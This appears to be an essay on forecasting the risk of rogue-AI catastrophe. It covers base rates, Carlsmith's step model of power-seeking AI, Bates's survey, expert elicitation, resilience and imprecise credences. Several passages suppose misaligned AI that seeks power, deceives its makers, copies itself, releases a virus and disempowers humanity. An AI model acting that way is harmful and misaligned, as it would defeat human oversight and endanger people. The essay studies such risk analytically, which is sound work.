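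If we give every outcome the same probability, our estimate for a rogue AI catastrophe depends on how we divide up the outcomes, even when our evidence stays the same. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets 50%. Catastrophe gets 25% if we list four outcomes: nobody builds a superintelligent system, somebody builds one and keeps control of it, it escapes and people stop it, or it escapes and causes a catastrophe. The total for catastrophe is 75% if we leave "no catastrophe" as a single outcome and divide catastrophes into those caused by biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of people.

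Laplace's rule has the same difficulty, though less obviously. It assumes that all underlying chances are equally probable, so a chance between 0 and 0.0001 is no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that many processes succeed only in rare cases, so the first interval deserves more weight. A comment on that paper adds that an even spread over probabilities is no longer even when the same chances are expressed as odds. Jeffreys designed his starting assumption to avoid this dependence on the scale, but it doesn't show how common rare disasters are.

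Modesty doesn't justify a smaller round number either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is roughly 700 times too high. He treated his ignorance as evidence that the event was fairly likely. It would be just as wrong to copy the geologists' figure for rogue AI, because they have a record of past eruptions and we have no comparable record for rogue AI.

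### What survivors can learn from surviving

A clean record has another problem when the event is human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Disasters that kill everyone might happen about once a century on one kind of planet and about once in a million years on another. Any observer on either kind is certain to find no such disaster in their planet's history. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and on this argument the record shouldn't change anyone's credence.

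Some people dispute the argument. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. Similarly, one might say that few people on the dangerous planets survive long enough to ask the question, so anyone who asks it is more likely to be on a safe one.

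Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from humanity's survival so far. A forecaster can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon, which would still be there if an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors. For rogue AI, the problem affects only estimates of extinction, since people who had lost control of the world to AI systems could still notice that they had. The lack of past cases is also weak evidence about the risk of losing control, but because past systems weren't capable enough to cause it.

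### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

In the best worked example of this kind of base rate, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked when people would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success.

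Davidson treated the effort to build AGI as a series of trials, as Laplace would have, but started with chances of success far below 50%. He then varied the year in which the trials began and the number of imaginary successes added to the record. He also tried measuring trials in years of research work or amounts of computing power instead of calendar years, and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His *Report on semi-informative priors* gave a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, the central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

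The 8% should not be used as a forecast now because AI has advanced so much since 2021. Davidson meant it as a starting point for someone who knew how long people had been trying but had not yet considered how close they were. The method is still worth copying because Davidson published both the range and the central figure and showed which assumptions produced them. A reader who thought computing power was a better measure than years could see how using it changed the estimate.

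His approach has a weakness that also affects any base rate for rogue AI. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that there was never a clear "first trial" of building AGI, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability and derive the rest from it. The reader also called the method useless. I think that goes too far, because varying the start date at least shows how much that choice matters, but the trials still aren't real repetitions of the same experiment.

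### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Narayanan and Kapoor noted that asteroid scientists have many small impacts to extrapolate from and a physical theory to guide them. An example from titotal shows that the theory matters as much as the number of cases.

Researchers compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph whose axes both increase by powers of ten. titotal extended the line to the whole human population, which gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would cause extinction in the next fifty years. He advised readers not to take the figure seriously. The data covered about three powers of ten, and the extension covered another seven. A slight downward curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope had also varied between 1.5 and 3,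 and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the result by a factor of more than ten billion.

There are far fewer deaths from AI to extrapolate from, and any trend fitted to them would describe today's systems. Even for asteroids, scientists can extrapolate how often a large one will head for Earth, but not whether people will manage to deflect it. Almost all of the uncertainty about rogue AI is of this second kind, because it concerns what people will build and how they will react.

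### Splitting the scenario into steps

Since past cases provide so little evidence, the forecaster has to think about how a catastrophe would come about. She can list the events that would all have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole scenario.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best-known attempt at such an estimate. He asked whether an existential catastrophe would result by 2070 from AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the world well enough to gain power over people.

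| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
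| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10%. Bates, a health economist whose essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* builds on this model, could not find any account of which steps had changed. That is a pity, because the six figures are useful largely for showing where a forecaster has changed her mind. Even certainty that people will be able to build such systems would raise the total only to 8%, so Carlsmith must have changed at least one other figure.

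### How the steps can mislead

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps influence each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, it is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and to account for everything that would follow from them.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump had to get through six stages, and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how the stages were connected.

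A simple model shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and a 50% chance that he is weak, with a 10% chance at each. Before the campaign, his chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%. But once he has survived one stage he is probably strong, and his chance of surviving the next is 82%. His chance of surviving all six is

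0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27

That is 27%, about seventeen times the answer we get by multiplying six 50% chances.

The steps towards rogue AI are connected in the same way. If alignment turns out to be hard enough that companies deploy misaligned systems, correcting those systems later will probably also be hard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models nevertheless assume independent parameters, which they say is rarely justified. In their example, a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling every connection quickly becomes impractical, because even ten parameters form forty-five pairs. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work tends to neglect these dependencies.

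A forecaster can also lower the overall probability just by adding steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even though 80% sounds high. If the AI could succeed without a step, that step doesn't belong in the product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tell modellers to leave out these "nice to haves" and to avoid counting the same possible failure twice.

Another way to end up too low is to leave out whole routes to disaster. Carlsmith's third step requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Suppose they turn out to be only slightly harder, and one careless company builds a misaligned one anyway. His product doesn't cover that. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is

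1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

If the main route has a 5% probability and all other routes together have 3%, the total probability is about 8%. When routes share a step, the forecaster has to estimate that step once and combine only the probabilities of what follows it.

A forecaster can't list every way AI could cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI could cause harms nobody has yet imagined, and that the usual mathematics of probability needs events we can describe. Engineers deal with this by adding a "leak" term for causes they haven't modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Partly because of such choices, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A forecaster who wants a best guess has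 to include some probability for unlisted causes, even though she can do little to justify the figure.

Most people who don't split a scenario into steps overestimate its probability. A detailed story in which an AI deceives its makers, copies itself and releases a virus can sound likely because each event leads naturally to the next, but every added detail makes the story less probable. titotal points out that presidential campaigns do wear down outsiders, and that anyone who ignored the stages would have overestimated the chances of earlier candidates like Herman Cain. Silver was right to consider the stages, but he should have given the later ones higher probabilities.

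### When the average and the typical case differ

Forecasters are usually unsure of each step's probability, and that uncertainty affects the product in a way people rarely expect. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk about Carlsmith's steps, reworded to assume AGI and to exclude catastrophes that someone had deliberately told the AI to cause. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked about the whole scenario directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

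Bates then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, an average that gives much more weight to very low values, was 1.6%.

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, one low estimate can make the whole scenario unlikely, because high estimates for the other steps can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%.

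Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and called 1.6% the best estimate. I think the second claim is misleading if we want a credence. Suppose you think the risk is either 0.1%, 1% or 40%, and find these equally plausible. The median is 1% and the geometric mean is 1.6%. But if you had to price a bet on the catastrophe, you would have to count the one-in-three chance that the risk is 40%, and a fair price would reflect the ordinary mean:

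(0.1% + 1% + 40%) / 3 = 13.7%

The median describes the typical case, while the mean gives your credence that the catastrophe will happen. In Bates's simulation, the mean must be close to 18.7%, because the average of many products equals the product of the averages when each answer is drawn independently. The simulation shows that most of the original 18.7% came from a minority of very dangerous combinations of answers, not that the estimate was too high.

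Drawing the answers separately also produces combinations of opinions that nobody held. A person who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, but the simulation could pair her answer on alignment with an optimist's answer on containment. Murray, Barrett and colleagues avoid this in their risk models by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. The spread of answers among the 42 people also isn't the same as one person's uncertainty.

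Bates's most useful result may be that, apart from answers about deliberate misuse, the answers that best separated the safe worlds from the dangerous ones were about whether an AI's power would grow until it had disempowered nearly everyone. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the probability of this at 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% for the whole group, and differed much less from the group on the other steps. Two forecasters who disagree about the total could therefore save time by first discussing whether an AI could be contained.

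### Asking experts about each step

More recent risk models use experts in a more structured way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, start by describing a scenario in enough detail for an expert to estimate each part. For a cyberattack, the parts are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at every stage, and the damage.

The experts then estimate how AI would change each value. They might read a task from a hacking benchmark and consider an AI that can reliably solve that task but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate how likely a criminal group with access to this AI is to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them.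 A computer draws values from the resulting distributions thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and the relevant field, and few people do. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) recruited nine cybersecurity experts, who completed two rounds of estimates for one of nine scenarios. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated estimates generally showed a smaller increase in risk than the human ones, with less uncertainty. The researchers advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

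It isn't clear that splitting an estimate into steps makes the total more accurate. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested that researchers would do better to describe an AI's abilities to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the yearly risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues think this has some merit. Small questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step matters most. But two experts may imagine different attacks when they answer, so the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could happen. It seems sensible to ask both ways. If the product of the step estimates is far from the direct answer, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out why is probably more useful than averaging them.

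Rogue AI is harder to model than cybercrime because there is no earlier rate of AI systems escaping control. Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so modellers can start from that rate and estimate how much AI adds. For rogue AI, experts can look at laboratory evidence about abilities such as deception and self-copying, but Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies and judged that none convincingly showed that its results would carry over to real use. They called loss of control "weakly plausible" and stressed that this described the evidence and was not a probability. Experts who estimate the steps in a rogue AI model therefore still rely mostly on judgment, although on smaller questions.

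### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Suppose a company argues that its safeguards would fail only once in a million times. The argument may look sound, but arguments that look sound are sometimes wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to take this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

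Say there is a 1% chance that the company's argument has a serious flaw, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then the probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

This is about 0.05%, or 500 times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so making the safeguards ten times better on paper would hardly change the total, while having outsiders check the argument might change it a lot. A probability of one in a million is believable only if the chance of a serious error in the reasoning is extremely small, or if the event would be very unlikely even without the argument.

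Good physicists have made errors of this kind. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. More care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected that error.

A flawed argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely, however. The forecaster has to ask what she would believe without the argument, and her base rate provides that estimate. The correction moves her towards the base rate, so it can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Suppose her argument for doom yields 90%, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is badly flawed, and without it she would believe 2%. Her estimate should then be about 64%.

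Sceptics often make this sort of allowance informally. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes people who can find no specific error in a prediction about AI but reject it because abstract arguments with many steps are "fairly often wrong in unexpected ways". This belief is reasonable, but to use the formula they have to estimate how often such arguments are wrong. The same doubt applies to abstract arguments that AI will be safe.

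Consider a forecaster who gets 5% for rogue AI by 2036 from her steps and 8% after adding other routes. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her analysis is fundamentally mistaken, in which case she would fall back on a base rate of 1%. Her first estimate is

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 1% = 5.9%

If she had instead used Laplace's rule and counted from 1956, her fallback would have been 12% and her estimate 9.2%. She should keep both results, because the difference comes from a choice of base rate that she couldn't settle with her evidence.

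## Showing how much evidence stands behind the estimate

The forecaster's estimate is 5.9%, or 9.2% with the other base rate. Either figure would look the same whether she had spent an afternoon on it or ten years. Scott Alexander doesn't see this as a fault. He describes three cases in which the right probability of heads is 50%. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, he suspects the coin is biased but doesn't know which way. In the third, he knows nothing about the process, which could be a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Its outcomes are split into two groups, one called "heads", and he doesn't know which group that is.

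Alexander knows a lot about the fair coin and next to nothing about the mystery process, but he never has a reason to favour heads. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that people can ask separately how much information the speaker has. A plain "no" also leaves out how much evidence is behind it. He would give that answer if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because dozens of good studies have found that they don't, and also if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be strange if it were true.

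He is right that one number can't show both how likely an event is and how much evidence supports the estimate. But most people who read Hubinger's 10% in a newspaper couldn't ask him about his evidence. Forecasters should explain how much evidence they have when they publish an estimate.

### Balance and weight

In his 1921 book on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the direction in which the evidence points from its weight, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight.

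The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had illustrated the point decades earlier with a bag of beans. Suppose we draw one red bean and one black bean, then keep drawing until we have five hundred of each. We would give the next bean about a 50% chance of being black both after two draws and after a thousand, so the extra draws add weight to the estimate without changing it.

Only relevant evidence counts, and its weight is hard to measure outside simple cases like drawing beans from a bag. A laboratory test of deception and an argument about incentives have no common unit of comparison, and counting studies would reward citing ones that add little.

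### Resilience

Forecasters can more easily say how far an estimate is likely to move. A credence is resilient if its holder wouldn't expect new evidence to change it much. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about this property in 1977 and called it "resiliency". A 50% credence in heads is very resilient for the fair coin, because more tosses would hardly change it. It is much less resilient for the coin of unknown bias, since ten heads in a row would change it a lot.

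Weight and resilience usually grow together, but not always. A juror might hear two weeks of consistent testimony before a laboratory technician admits that he mixed up the blood samples. She then has more relevant evidence than before, but she is less sure how the next witness will affect her opinion.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating an estimate's resilience, meaning how much it might change with further thought. Lewis would have someone whose best guess is 0.37, but who feels very unsure, say 0.37 and add that another hour of thought might move the figure up or down by a factor of two. Saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" instead throws away information, and the listener can't tell from "roughly" how rough the figure is. Rounding can also distort later calculations. Someone who rounds a 12% chance of famine down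 to 10% introduces an error of one sixth and carries the same proportional error into anything they multiply by that figure.

Resilience is easiest to see in the arithmetic of repeated events. Statisticians often represent an uncertain rate with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads confidence over the possible rates between 0 and 1. Its two numbers act like counts of past occurrences and non-occurrences, so Beta(1, 9) is like having seen one occurrence and nine non-occurrences. The probability of an occurrence on the next trial is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 10% for both Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900), although the second is like having seen 100 times as many cases. To update, we add 1 to the first number after an occurrence and 1 to the second after a non-occurrence. Laplace's rule of succession is the same procedure starting from Beta(1, 1).

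| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the next trial | 10% | 10% |
| After one new occurrence | 18% | 10.1% |
| After one new non-occurrence | 9.1% | 9.99% |
| Range holding 95% of the confidence about the rate | 0.3% to 34% | 8% to 12% |
| At least one occurrence in ten trials | 53% | 65% |

One new occurrence raises the estimate from the thin record by eight percentage points and the estimate from the thick record by a tenth of a point. As the bottom row shows, two people can agree on 10% for a single trial and still disagree about the probabilities for ten trials, because doubt about the rate makes the trials tend to turn out alike, as with the ten companies that shared a method.

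The possible movements have to balance. A person with Beta(1, 9) expects a one-in-ten chance of going up by about eight points and a nine-in-ten chance of going down by about one, and these average out to no change. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should raise her credence now. This puts a condition on remarks like "up or down by a factor of two". Suppose the forecaster gives rogue AI 6% and expects a year of research to take her to either 12% or 3%. She must think 3% twice as likely as 12%, since

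1/3 × 12% + 2/3 × 3% = 6%

If she thought the two equally likely, her credence should already be 7.5%.

When the forecaster states how resilient her estimate is, she also needs to specify the kind of evidence and the time allowed. Another hour of thought might hardly change the estimate, but a year of alignment experiments might change it a great deal. If anyone is alive at the end of 2036, the estimate will be 0 or 100% by then, because the outcome will be known.

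### What a probability of a probability can mean

A Beta distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability. This makes sense for a coin, because a coin has a bias that we could discover by tossing it. But a rogue AI catastrophe by 2036 will happen once or not at all, and there is no series of identical decades whose rate we could discover. Alexander dismisses "meta-probabilities" as something philosophers have defined properly only for toy examples.

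But a forecaster who says that her probability is "5.9%, though it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%" can still mean something definite. She may be unsure about a fact that affects the risk. Suppose she gives a 10% credence to the claim that current alignment methods will fail on superintelligent systems without anyone noticing in time. If they will, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If they won't, she puts it at 1%. Her overall credence is then

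0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%

The 50% and the 1% are the probabilities she would assign if she learned the answer to a question about alignment methods, not rival guesses at a hidden "true probability". This gives her estimate a degree of resilience even though the catastrophe can't happen more than once.

She may instead doubt her own reasoning. A person who has done a long multiplication by hand can be unsure of the answer, even though the numbers fully determine it. A forecaster can likewise be unsure what her evidence supports. An experiment would reduce her doubt about alignment methods, but having a colleague check her work might do more to reduce her doubt about her reasoning. It helps if she tells the reader which doubt she has.

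In either case the spread averages out to a single credence, so giving a spread still commits the forecaster to a number. Suppose someone with no idea about the risk spreads his confidence evenly over powers of ten, so that he thinks a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is just as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If his scale runs from one in a million up to certainty, his average is 7%. If it starts at one in a billion, the average is 5%. He meant to express ignorance, but his spread implies a rather high estimate that depends on where he cut off the scale.

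### Three kinds of confidence

American intelligence agencies have long attached both a probability and a level of confidence to their judgments. In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. This could have meant that they were 90% sure, or that most analysts agreed on something like 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, found little discussion of this ambiguity at the time. The agencies' later guidelines define confidence by several factors, including the number of sources and the possibility of deception, but don't explain how to combine them. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report three things separately.

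The reliability of the available evidence is how much an estimate depends on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's starting assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease simply because it is rare, or after a dozen negative tests. The probability might be about the same either way, but with the test results he could defend it to somebody who didn't share his assumptions.

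The range of reasonable opinion is how much sensible people could disagree about the right estimate. Climate scientists use detailed models and a lot of data, so their estimates don't depend much on prior assumptions. But teams with different models reach quite different conclusions about how much sea levels will rise.

Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects her estimate to change with further study, given the time and money she has. It is the opposite of resilience. For example, estimating the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 involves a lot of speculation and leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but another month of study would probably not change a specialist's estimate much.

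The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why it helps to report a probability separately from the strength of the evidence behind it. In autumn 2010, analysts suspected that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama asked for more information. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff had had a run of successes, whereas he remembered the mistakes about Iraq. By spring 2011, the agency had tried every practical way of learning who was inside, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the residents would leave. The disagreement remained and the evidence was still circumstantial, but waiting longer was unlikely to resolve the question, and Obama ordered the raid.

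In 2007 George W. Bush had made the opposite choice about a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, deciding not to strike it. Michael Hayden, who was running the CIA, told him that the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme. But Hayden could report this only with low confidence because he couldn't find the other parts of the programme. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk.

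Reliability is the hardest of the three to rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser use al-Kibar as an example of near certainty without reliable evidence, and a few pages later they describe the evidence about it as more reliable than the evidence about Abbottabad. Both statements can be true, since the second is a comparison, but they would be little help to an analyst who had to choose between "low" and "high".

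Standard decision theory treats two gambles with the same probability and payoffs as equally good, even if one probability is much less reliable because little is known about that gamble. Reliability matters more when a government has to justify harming people, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting on a p(doom) largely for this reason.

### Whether people use the distinctions

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two survey experiments to test whether people could use these ideas. For one, they recruited 223 officials on a mid-career course at the National War College in Washington. About a third were civilians, and 12% were officers from other countries. The participation rate was 88% of those invited.

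Each official read three made-up cases. In one, intelligence analysts thought that rebels were holding five American hostages in a rural compound. In another, the target of a drone strike might be a senior terrorist, and in the third, the government was considering restrictions on air travel because of a reported plot. The researchers randomly varied four details. In the hostage case, for example, they varied the following: the chance the analysts gave that the hostages were there (60% or 75%), how much reliable evidence the analysts had (little or a lot), how much they disagreed (minimally or significantly), and whether they thought more investigation could substantially change their assessment. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, whether to act, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in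 public.

All four details affected the answers. A higher probability, less disagreement and a lower chance of a change of mind each increased support for acting by a statistically significant amount. The effect of reliable evidence on support narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), but reliable evidence did affect other answers, especially about public controversy. As the researchers had predicted, the prospect of new information affected willingness to wait the most, about twice as much as it affected any other answer.

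Disagreement among the analysts also affected the officials' willingness to wait, more than it affected anything else, which Friedman and Zeckhauser had not predicted. When the analysts thought that their estimate could still change, the officials' average willingness to wait for more information was 5.3 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 5.2 if they agreed. When the analysts didn't expect it to change, the averages were 5.0 and 4.3. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, and it is if the officials took the disagreement as a hint that more work would help after all. But if the officials believed that the estimate wouldn't change, many of them were asking to wait even though they expected to learn nothing from it.

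In the other experiment, the researchers paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most had no special interest in politics. Each answered ten questions from a list of twenty, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election or whether Britain would leave the European Union by the end of that year. After giving a probability, they rated on a five-point scale whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could substantially change their own.

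Participants gave all three kinds of confidence the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases their ratings differed by at least three points. The correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53. Careless clicking could also produce differences, so the researchers tested whether particular questions consistently raised or lowered a given rating, after controlling for the probability and the other two ratings. About two thirds of these effects were statistically significant. On Clinton's chances, for example, people thought they had a lot of reliable information and were unlikely to change their minds, but they also thought reasonable people could disagree.

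The two experiments are good evidence that people can tell the three ideas apart without training, but not that their ratings are accurate. Nobody checked whether the answers that people called changeable changed more than the others, although this would be easy to test. The officials responded to sentences that somebody else had written, and the experiment couldn't show whether such sentences lead to better decisions.

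For rogue AI, the forecaster's evidence would rate low on reliability, since swapping one defensible base rate for another moves her estimate from 5.9% to 9.2%. How responsive her estimate is to new information depends on whether anyone is about to learn something about alignment methods. She should work out the range of reasonable opinion separately rather than guess it from her own doubts. Friedman and Zeckhauser define that range through the analyst's uncertainty about the right estimate, but the two can differ, as they did for the jurors after six weeks of testimony.

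### Using a range as the credence itself

Some philosophers think that a forecaster with evidence this thin shouldn't have a precise credence. Elga (2010) argues against this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but also gives its best-known example. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It would be strange to insist on 54%, or any other exact number. An imprecise credence instead represents your belief with a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%.

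The philosopher James Joyce argues that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On his account, a person should keep every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude, and the width of the set shows how unspecific the evidence is. Alexander's fair coin would get exactly 50%, because the evidence excludes everything else, while his mystery process would get a wide interval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that refusing to name a number could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one, rather than from confusion. More computing power or a better brain wouldn't help, because the gap is in the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that statisticians, psychologists and economists also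 use models of this kind.

The view fits how people often choose. If you are exactly 50% confident that a coin will land heads, an extra dollar for winning on heads should decide which side you back. But if you can bet on toothpaste coming next or on something else coming next, an extra dollar for winning on toothpaste may well leave you as undecided as before.

The first practical difficulty with using an interval is choosing its ends. If the evidence can't justify 37%, it is hard to see how it could justify stopping at 80% and not at 81%. Starting with everything from 0 to 100% and letting the evidence narrow it down doesn't solve the problem. A set that broad contains starting opinions that barely change with evidence, such as Beta(1, 1,000,000,000), which would still be close to zero after a thousand occurrences in a row. It also contains similar opinions near 100%, so the interval would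 never shrink. To learn anything, a person has to exclude some starting opinions, and that takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a single number.

Elga objects that nobody has explained how a person with an imprecise credence should act. He imagines offering you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, care only about money, and won't change your opinion about the rain between them.

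| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets gives you $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. Nobody with a precise credence would make it, because bet A is worth taking if your credence in rain is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. If your credence is instead the whole interval from 10% to 80%, bet A looks good at the bottom of the interval and bad at the top, so it seems permissible to refuse it. Bet B looks bad at the bottom and good at the top, so it seems permissible to refuse that too. If you refuse both for these reasons, you give up a guaranteed $5.

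A defender of imprecise credences needs a rule that forbids this. One option is to bet as though your credence were the midpoint of the interval, here 45%, and so pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague for a credence of 45%, it is also too vague for a price of $45. The rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone completely ignorant about which of three candidates will win gives each an interval from 0 to 100%. The midpoints are 50% each and add up to 150%, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whoever wins) against anyone who used them to bet.

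Another option is for your credence to narrow when you act. Refusing bet A would commit you to a credence of at least 60%, and you would then have to accept bet B. Elga points out that under this rule, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could keep your interval but have to take bet B because refusing it would complete a foolish sequence, or break a plan you made when you refused bet A. Elga answers that bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you bet A. If you care only about money, the past offer should make no difference.

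This answer is the weakest part of Elga's case, because it assumes that a rational person never has reason to stick to a plan for its own sake. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, goes further and argues that choices spread over time support imprecise credences, once we notice how complicated our intuitions about those choices are. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that handles Elga's two bets correctly, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

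The dispute about what perfect rationality requires is still open, but scoring is a more serious problem for a working forecaster. We can score ordinary probabilities so that people expect to do best by stating their real credence. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem showing that no scoring rule does this for imprecise credences. A forecaster who answers with intervals therefore loses one of the main incentives for honesty.

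Two people can reasonably disagree about a probability without either of them having an imprecise credence. Elga says his argument requires each person to have a sharp credence, but doesn't require everyone with the same evidence to have the same one. A forecaster can therefore hold 5.9% while accepting that someone else could reasonably hold 1% or 20%.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposes a different way to replace the single number. Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your evidence supports a star on the next roll with a strength of 1/6, because you know of one star among the six sides. The possibility of a star is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides. You might put the likelihood of a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one.

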